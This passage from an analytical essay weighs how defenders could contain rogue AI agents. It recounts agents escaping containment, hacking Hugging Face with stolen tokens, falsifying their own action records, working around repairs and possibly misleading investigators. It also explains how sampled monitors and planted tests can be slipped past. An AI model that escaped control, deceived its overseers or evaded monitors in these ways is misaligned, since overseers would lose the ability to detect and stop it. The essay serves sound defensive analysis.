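A rogue AI might also strike within hours, though speed alone doesn't decide who wins. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an attacker who has to break through n defenses while the defender searches for it. If each defense takes time τ to break and the defender detects intruders at rate λ, the attacker's chance of getting through unnoticed is

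e^(−λτn).

If both sides become ten times faster, λτ and this chance stay the same. The attacker can make ten times as many attempts in a given period, but when λτ is 1, three more defenses are enough to make up for that.

The danger is that the attacker speeds up more than the defender. With ten defenses and λτ equal to 1, an attempt has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success. If the attacker doubles its speed and the defender doesn't, the chance rises to about 1 in 150. So an attack within hours is most worrying if defenders still wait for people to respond. Defenders can also slow the attacker down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions. And attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms, as the SolarWinds spies did.

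Even a fast defender has to know whom to act against. Sri Lanka's government always knew it was fighting the Tigers. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, however, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it.

### When copies fail together

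If the defender has the same model as the rogue, it can put thousands of copies in the rogue's situation to see what they do. No general has been able to do this with an enemy commander. But an attack that fools one AI guard will probably fool every copy of it too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and warns that the copies' agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable.

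Adding more copies does little to solve this. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated betting market with 50 questions. The correlation for copies of the same model was about 0.68, so the ten were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. The market was right 68% of the time, no better than one agent working alone.

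Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. In the same study, the correlation between different models was about 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same text. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company.

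These figures probably exaggerate the shared flaws, because when something unlikely happens, even excellent forecasters working independently will all be wrong in the same direction. But models also share mistakes that unlikely events can't explain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts.

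Layered defenses are much weaker when the layers share flaws. If ten independent defenses each fail 43% of the time, an attack gets past all of them only about once in 4,600 attempts. If all ten are copies of one AI guard with the same blind spots, an attack could get past them 43% of the time. These studies measure mistakes, though, so they provide little evidence about whether models from different companies would also share misaligned goals.

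### What the law allows a defender to do

Unlike a rogue, aligned AIs would have to obey the law, which is a fundamental asymmetry according to the 2025 essay that quotes Toby Ord on early rebellions. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers, but it couldn't break into other people's to remove a rogue. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after someone broke the law, so it couldn't stop an AI that gained power through lawful persuasion. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war by doing so. Some owners may want their AI to take over, so they would refuse to let anyone shut it down.

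Legal limits have already hindered defenders. Some registries wouldn't block Conficker's addresses without a court order, and Microsoft's contracts stopped it from telling one federal agency that another was under attack.

However, as the essay acknowledges, lawful defenders have money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities. After NotPetya, for example, ports let Maersk's cargo through without customs clearance, which they wouldn't do for a criminal. But such help takes time to arrive, so the legal asymmetry matters most in a fast attack, when defenders can't wait for it or for a court order.

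The essay also argues that if a rogue can take over by winning in a single domain, such as biological weapons, then the defenders' success in every other domain would not prevent the takeover. It calls this a theorem, but the claim is true by definition, and its importance depends on whether any such domain exists. If there were five, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each one, they would have only a 77% chance of holding all five.

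But a rogue usually has to complete several steps to win even one domain. In the essay's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. Defenders could prevent this takeover by blocking any one of the first three steps.

### Cortés and the size of the gap

Bengio expected good AIs to help against a rogue of comparable intelligence, but a rogue might be more capable. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020) that a modest advantage might be enough for an AI with almost no resources to defeat everyone else, though many people assume it would need godlike abilities.

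Kokotajlo's examples are Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513; Hernán Cortés, who invaded Mexico in 1519; and Francisco Pizarro, who invaded Peru about a decade later. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armor for the Aztecs' cloth armor. Based on their equipment, he would have expected them to beat a force ten times their size, but by his estimate they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size.

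He explains this by treating conquest as a kind of diplomacy. Each victory brought the invaders new allies, who fought in the next battle. He says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

Historians and archaeologists give those allies even more credit. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought Cortés in September 1519 and then joined him. It gave him food, a safe place to retreat to and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Carballo cites the historian Matthew Restall, who considers it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* adds that hundreds of thousands of other people helped Cortés by not defending the Aztecs.

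The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is therefore misleading, because by the end Cortés's side was a large coalition. But his alliances support Kokotajlo's view that a small group can gain power by recruiting others. According to Carballo, the Tlaxcaltecs had their own reasons to join. They wanted to overturn the existing order, and they were used to empires that collected taxes and left local politics alone. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain ended up ruling them. A rogue AI could also win over companies or governments that hoped to use it against their rivals, just as Sri Lanka's government once armed the Tigers against India.

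Disease also helped the Spaniards. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance in 1521, and the Indigenous population of North America fell by up to 90% in the years after contact. Even if the Aztecs had lost 90% of their strength before the fighting ended, a 10,000-to-1 advantage would still have been 1,000 to 1. But an epidemic also kills leaders and breaks chains of command, so counting the survivors understates the damage. Disease can't explain the Portuguese conquests, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

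These cases are therefore weak evidence that a rogue AI with only a modest advantage could defeat a united majority. They are better evidence that a majority's resources may be of little use if its members hate one another.

### Values that cost something

A majority could also lose because its values put it at a disadvantage. In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if technical alignment were solved and every AI served its owner's values. He imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle space, locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else wouldn't burn it, so the locusts would pull ahead. A truce wouldn't help, because consuming resources is what locusts want.

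This is an objection to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, since the majority can't copy the locusts' plan without destroying what it cares about. Carlsmith also gives less exotic examples. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, and take time to consider whether they are doing the right thing.

Stopping anyone from creating locusts would require surveillance and control that could lead to tyranny or stagnation, though Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it. One commenter was more optimistic and estimated about an 80% chance that space warfare would favor defense, which would limit the harm locusts could do. These concerns are about the very long term, but the disadvantages of having good values can matter much sooner.

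The economist Sylvain Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models that cost with AI farmers who grow hops or barley and trade in pairs to make beer. Aligned farmers send a share s of their beer to humans and use the rest to expand, while selfish farmers use all of it to expand. To protect themselves, the aligned farmers refuse to trade with selfish ones. If a fraction u of the farmers are selfish, a selfish farmer finds a willing partner with probability u and an aligned farmer with probability 1 − u. The selfish farmers therefore grow faster when u is greater than (1 − s)(1 − u), or

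u > (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If the aligned farmers give humans half of their beer, the selfish farmers win once they make up more than a third of the population, so an aligned majority of 60% would lose.

Chassang also ran simulations in which an OpenAI model made decisions for 100 farms and could rewrite each farm's principles. Over 100 rounds, the average alignment rate was 14% when the farms started with a rule to share but no rule to be selective about partners. It was 27% when they also started with rules to avoid selfish partners and partners who weren't selective themselves. The best result, 33%, came from aligned farms that compromised when they were losing, by relaxing these rules when sharing became rare and giving humans less when their partners weren't committed to sharing. Even then, alignment declined over time.

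In the model, farmers can read one another's principles, but real AIs may be able to hide theirs. Chassang also notes that this kind of enforcement fails if a few large producers don't need to trade.

### Bacteria and insurgents

Chassang compares rogue AIs with bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria. The OpenAI agents passed on ideas in a similar way, including the mistaken belief that the grader would check their methods, though there is no sign that they made full copies of themselves.

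Too low a dose of an antibiotic can favor resistant bacteria, and Chassang argues that AIs exposed to weak safeguards can likewise learn to evade them. OpenAI's incomplete repairs in early July 2026, which the agents soon got around, may be an example. Doctors also keep some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. Chassang suggests keeping some of the most capable models in reserve for monitoring and intervention, so that rogue agents can't learn to evade them in advance.

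Because bacteria can't plan, Chassang also compares rogue AIs with insurgents hiding among civilians. Governments often depend on those civilians for information, and the AI agents around a rogue could similarly serve as a "distributed detection system". Developers would train them to recognize misbehavior, save the evidence and report it. This might work better with AIs than with civilians, who may stay silent for fear of reprisals.

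The evidence so far is discouraging, but it isn't a fair test of Chassang's proposal. Investigators found no agent that told a human about the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing suggests that OpenAI had trained its agents to report one another. A greater difficulty is that rogue agents could make false reports about aligned ones, much as the governor of Kandahar had the coalition attack his personal enemies.

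### What happens as both sides invest more

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that even if both sides increase their efforts equally, the balance between them can change. Suppose that a piece of software has N unknown flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and repairs them. The attacker can then use, on average,

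A × (1 − D/N)

flaws. If N is 1,000 and each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 usable flaws. If each finds 500, it has 250. If each finds 900, it is back to 90, and if each finds all 1,000, it has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

By the same formula, if the defender finds 99 flaws for each one the attacker finds, the attacker never has more than about 2.5 usable flaws on average. But the attacker has at least one on average until the defender has found about 89% of all the flaws. A rogue that needs only one flaw could therefore remain dangerous until the defender's search was nearly complete.

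The model assumes that no new flaws appear, although new software always brings more. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favors the defender. The similarity that makes AI guards fail together could therefore also help them fix flaws before a rogue exploits them.

Organizations also improve at different speeds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to organizations with weak security, where more investment by both sides may still help the attacker. The same advance in AI could make a large technology company safer and a small hospital less safe.

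The defender's eventual advantage depends on whether it can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can do this, because too many interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and 100 get through when 1,000 are fired at 1,000.

They leave pathogens to future work, but pathogens are probably the most important case for the containment claim, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology already favors the attacker and that AI may increase this advantage. If so, more AI on both sides could eventually make computers safer while leaving people more vulnerable to engineered diseases.

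## Defenses that the record supports

AI companies and the US government have introduced or proposed many defenses since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nearly all protect computers and would do little against an engineered disease. Few have faced a real attack yet, so much of the evidence for them comes from the older cases.

### Finding a rogue sooner

OpenAI's main way of catching misaligned agents is software that reads their chains of thought and checks their actions for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. It wasn't running on the tests that led to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires it for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

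According to the technology site tbreak, the monitoring uses classifiers to inspect a sample of the tokens that an agent processes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions more closely. This should work well against agents as open as the ones in July. If the classifiers checked a random 1% of tokens and recognized every incriminating one they saw, an agent that produced 500 incriminating tokens would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. An agent that produced only 20 would have an 82% chance.

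OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that an honest agent has no reason to touch. In the million-login example, false alarms made the real one hard to find. Decoys largely avoid this problem because innocent users rarely set them off, though a rogue that recognizes a decoy can leave it alone.

Agents that already have permission to use a system are harder to catch. The Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that such an agent can gather data, passwords and influence through many small steps that each comply with the rules, and that it has no colleagues who might notice it behaving strangely. Companies may not know which agents they have. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) cites a warning that accounts belonging to software are multiplying beyond what existing systems can track.

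Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but they can't contain activity they don't detect. The historical cases mostly support this, since the richer side usually did well once it knew where to look. But OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June and misjudged it, so better detection also has to include interpreting alarms correctly.

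Understanding AI security incidents takes time. Bomey and Sabin's *The future is AI vs. AI* (2026) in Axios reports that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them in September 2026, although companies had publicly revealed only dozens. If there were 20,000 and each took an hour to review, ten people would need about a year. If ten of the incidents were serious and staff had time to read only a random 1,000, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the serious ones.

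People therefore have to let AI do most of the reading, as the outside investigators of the July attack did. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

Shared records could help companies recognize problems that others have already had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. This is fairly good evidence for disclosure, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have announced its finding when it did if OpenAI hadn't disclosed the attack.

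Public records of AI incidents still contain little detail. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, gives an AI-written summary of what happened and the reason for including it. An entry like this is useful for counting incidents but not for spotting the next one. Companies have also proposed a common way to report incidents and preserve agents' records, like an aircraft's flight recorder. This would help most if it covered near misses, which are far more common than disasters and less embarrassing to report.

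### Stopping it faster

A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alarms. On June 27 OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so it continued. Under a rule it announced in August, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Doubt now leads to a pause. This is an improvement, but it might not have stopped the June test. Staff couldn't have called the alarm false, because they had traced it to a real message board. But the alarm began with a network scan, which might not have counted as severe.

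Pausing on weak evidence can be worthwhile. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a $4 million investigation, it saves money on average when the alert has more than a 1.25% chance of being real.

But false alarms add up. If a company launches 30,000 agents and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, staff will have 30 alarms to check, which will take 15 hours at half an hour each. If they all arrive together, a small team will have to pause most of the work and may soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

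The rule must also specify who may stop a test. OpenAI lets the staff who receive an alert end the experiment, and is working out who must approve a restart. It is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert, which would matter most on weekends. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wants organizations to authorize responses in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Some registries lost time against the Conficker worm because nobody had authorized their responses in advance.

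OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a halt that takes effect within 35 seconds once someone orders it. An agent can't think or act without repeatedly asking OpenAI's servers to run the model. When the company wants to stop a job, a system called Control Room marks it, and the servers refuse the job's next request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to permissions that the servers store temporarily, and adds that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it oversees, so a rogue can't escape by attacking it.

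The 35-second halt adds only about 1% to the total delay, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and they may take another 30 minutes to decide. In that hour, a group that doubled every half hour, as the agents' message board did at first, would quadruple.

OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk is high enough, and training stops automatically if a model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. But a halt works only on agents that depend on OpenAI's servers. It doesn't cancel passwords the agents have stolen or remove programs they have installed on other people's machines.

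### Making it easier to act together

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (which sets technical standards), NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The table lists the practices by stage, along with a failure from this summer that each stage might have prevented.

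| Stage | Practices | Failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | Many research jobs shared one login for OpenAI's internal server |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Nothing was checking the agents' chains of thought |
| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; shut down unwanted activity | OpenAI let the test continue after June 27 |
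| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Agents were back online within a day of the restart |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately until July 20 |

The agencies also define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security. A near miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident. Such definitions matter because OpenAI found that the agents' behavior didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Specialists in different teams each had part of the relevant expertise, much as the CIA and the FBI did in 2001.

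Reporting incidents to affected parties could have helped as early as May. On May 26, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. An immediate warning might have led Hugging Face to look for other exposed tokens. But it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the incident at the time, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July break-in.

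Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices focus especially on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Both kinds took part in the July attack. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI tests. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave the victims of rogue agents exposed. This criticism is fair because the advice mainly addresses the companies running the agents, while a small company that finds strange commands on its servers also needs to know whom to call.

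The practices are also voluntary, and a company that follows them takes on burdens that its competitors can avoid. Researchers quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* doubt that one company slowing down changes much. Ajeya Cotra, another of the outside investigators, told Axios that the industry needs rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, likewise proposes requiring companies to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

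Shared software may spread faster than shared rules. In September the chipmaker Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring and quarantining AI agents, and more than 100 companies took part. If the 110 registries in the Conficker case had all run software that responded to the same signal, nobody would have had to persuade them one at a time. But a flaw in the platform would expose every company that used it, as the backdoor in SolarWinds' software exposed the companies that used that software. There is no public evidence yet of how well Nvidia's platform works.

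### Letting defenders use capable models

Bomey and Sabin report that Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos model to investigate the July attack because Anthropic had designed it to limit its responses to some security requests. Such limits will probably become more important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra, a newer model, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Few people would want it to help everyone who claims to be defending against an attack.

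AI companies could solve much of this problem by vetting incident responders in advance and giving them models with fewer restrictions. The vetting has to happen in advance because victims have no time to prove who they are during an attack, and AI companies can't take their word for it. The group that used Claude to attack about thirty organizations in 2025, for example, claimed to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Vetting won't exclude every impostor, and someone could steal a responder's account, so AI companies would still need to monitor how people used these models.

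OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for giving defenders advanced AI. OpenAI thinks the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the defender gains from finding a flaw first. OpenAI also sells the models it wants defenders to use, and its *Safety* news page lists the November 5 launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and CrowdStrike have introduced security models too.

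Most of OpenAI's changes since July apply to its own research, so they do little for victims elsewhere. The company paused some training for two weeks in August, put its largest planned training run on hold, and blocked many other research jobs until they met a stricter security standard. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

OpenAI also now rewards its models for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. This addresses two of the main causes of the July attack. Many of the agents looked for help elsewhere because of tasks that may have been impossible, and one agent that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face went ahead when another agent wrote "GO".

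### Reducing the damage of the first move

A surprise attack does less damage if the attacker can reach only a few systems. The three agencies advise companies to give each agent only the access it needs for its task, use machines that they discard after the task, and block ways of copying a model or running it without monitoring. Banks thought tighter access limits would have cut Maersk's losses from NotPetya to a few hundred machines.

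Limits on computing power are harder to enforce when agents work together. In July, each agent had its own allowance, but the agents shared results and passed unfinished work to others with more time left. So a company also has to keep agents from communicating or limit the group's total use.

Patching is still worthwhile against AI attackers. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers tools that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. CISA has dealt with numerous such attacks on government agencies and essential services, and found that the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. It therefore recommends familiar measures, such as patching promptly, connecting fewer systems to the internet and using logins that are harder to steal.

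Patches can't stop an attacker from using a flaw nobody else knows about, and OpenAI's agents used such flaws several times. The three agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find them. OpenAI now surrounds risky jobs with two separate layers of network controls, so that one unknown flaw shouldn't be enough for an agent to get out. This helps only if the layers don't share a weak point. The earlier controls did share one, because they relied on the same internal server.

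Rehearsing recovery from an attack can reveal problems in time to fix them. A realistic drill at Maersk would probably have shown that every copy of its login database was online, and the company wouldn't have had to rely on a chance power cut to save one. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) summarizes CISA's advice to rehearse responses and keep central records that attackers can't alter. Records that AI agents can't reach are especially valuable because some OpenAI agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions.

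Governments could also prepare emergency plans for losing control of AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended such plans a year before the July attack. But nobody knows how well plans that work for a failed network would work against an opponent that could adapt to them.

### Whether the answer is more AI

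Many executives, researchers and security professionals think AI is the best defense against AI. People can't anticipate everything an agent might try. One executive compared the problem to forbidding a teenager to leave the house by any door or window, only for the teenager to build a bulldozer and drive it through the wall. Another AI might anticipate moves that people miss, and it could respond faster and read far more than they can.

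The July attack supports this argument, because AI helped Hugging Face discover the intruders and work out what they had done. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, offers a weaker reason for optimism: "We all need to hope that it's an engineering problem." He thinks AI companies keep advancing because they believe they can solve the problem. But they also have commercial reasons to continue, as does Nvidia, which sells the chips that both the agents and their monitors need.

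The most obvious objection is that monitoring uses computing power. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new controls will add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for parts of its training. For those parts, the company will get about 17% less training from the same chips. That is a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, but it gives a competitor that skips monitoring an advantage.

Adoption will also be slow. Bomey and Sabin note that some security teams are already overwhelmed by new threats and by deciding what to buy. Attackers choose their targets, so they can look for organizations that haven't caught up.

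The most serious objection is that the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or deliberately let misconduct pass. For example, the outside investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about an attack that its own copies took part in.

Companies can test a monitor by planting attacks and checking whether it catches them. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attacks like those. But a defender facing a hundred attempts needs a 99.95% success rate, and demonstrating that would take about 6,000 planted attacks without a miss. Even then, a real rogue might use a method that the tests didn't include, and a misaligned monitor might recognize the tests and behave well only during them.

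Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing the places where companies test their agents. The agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives they will look for new holes. She wants companies to stop producing models that are so determined to cheat. If that works, monitors will have fewer attacks to stop, but companies will still need the monitors to check whether it has.
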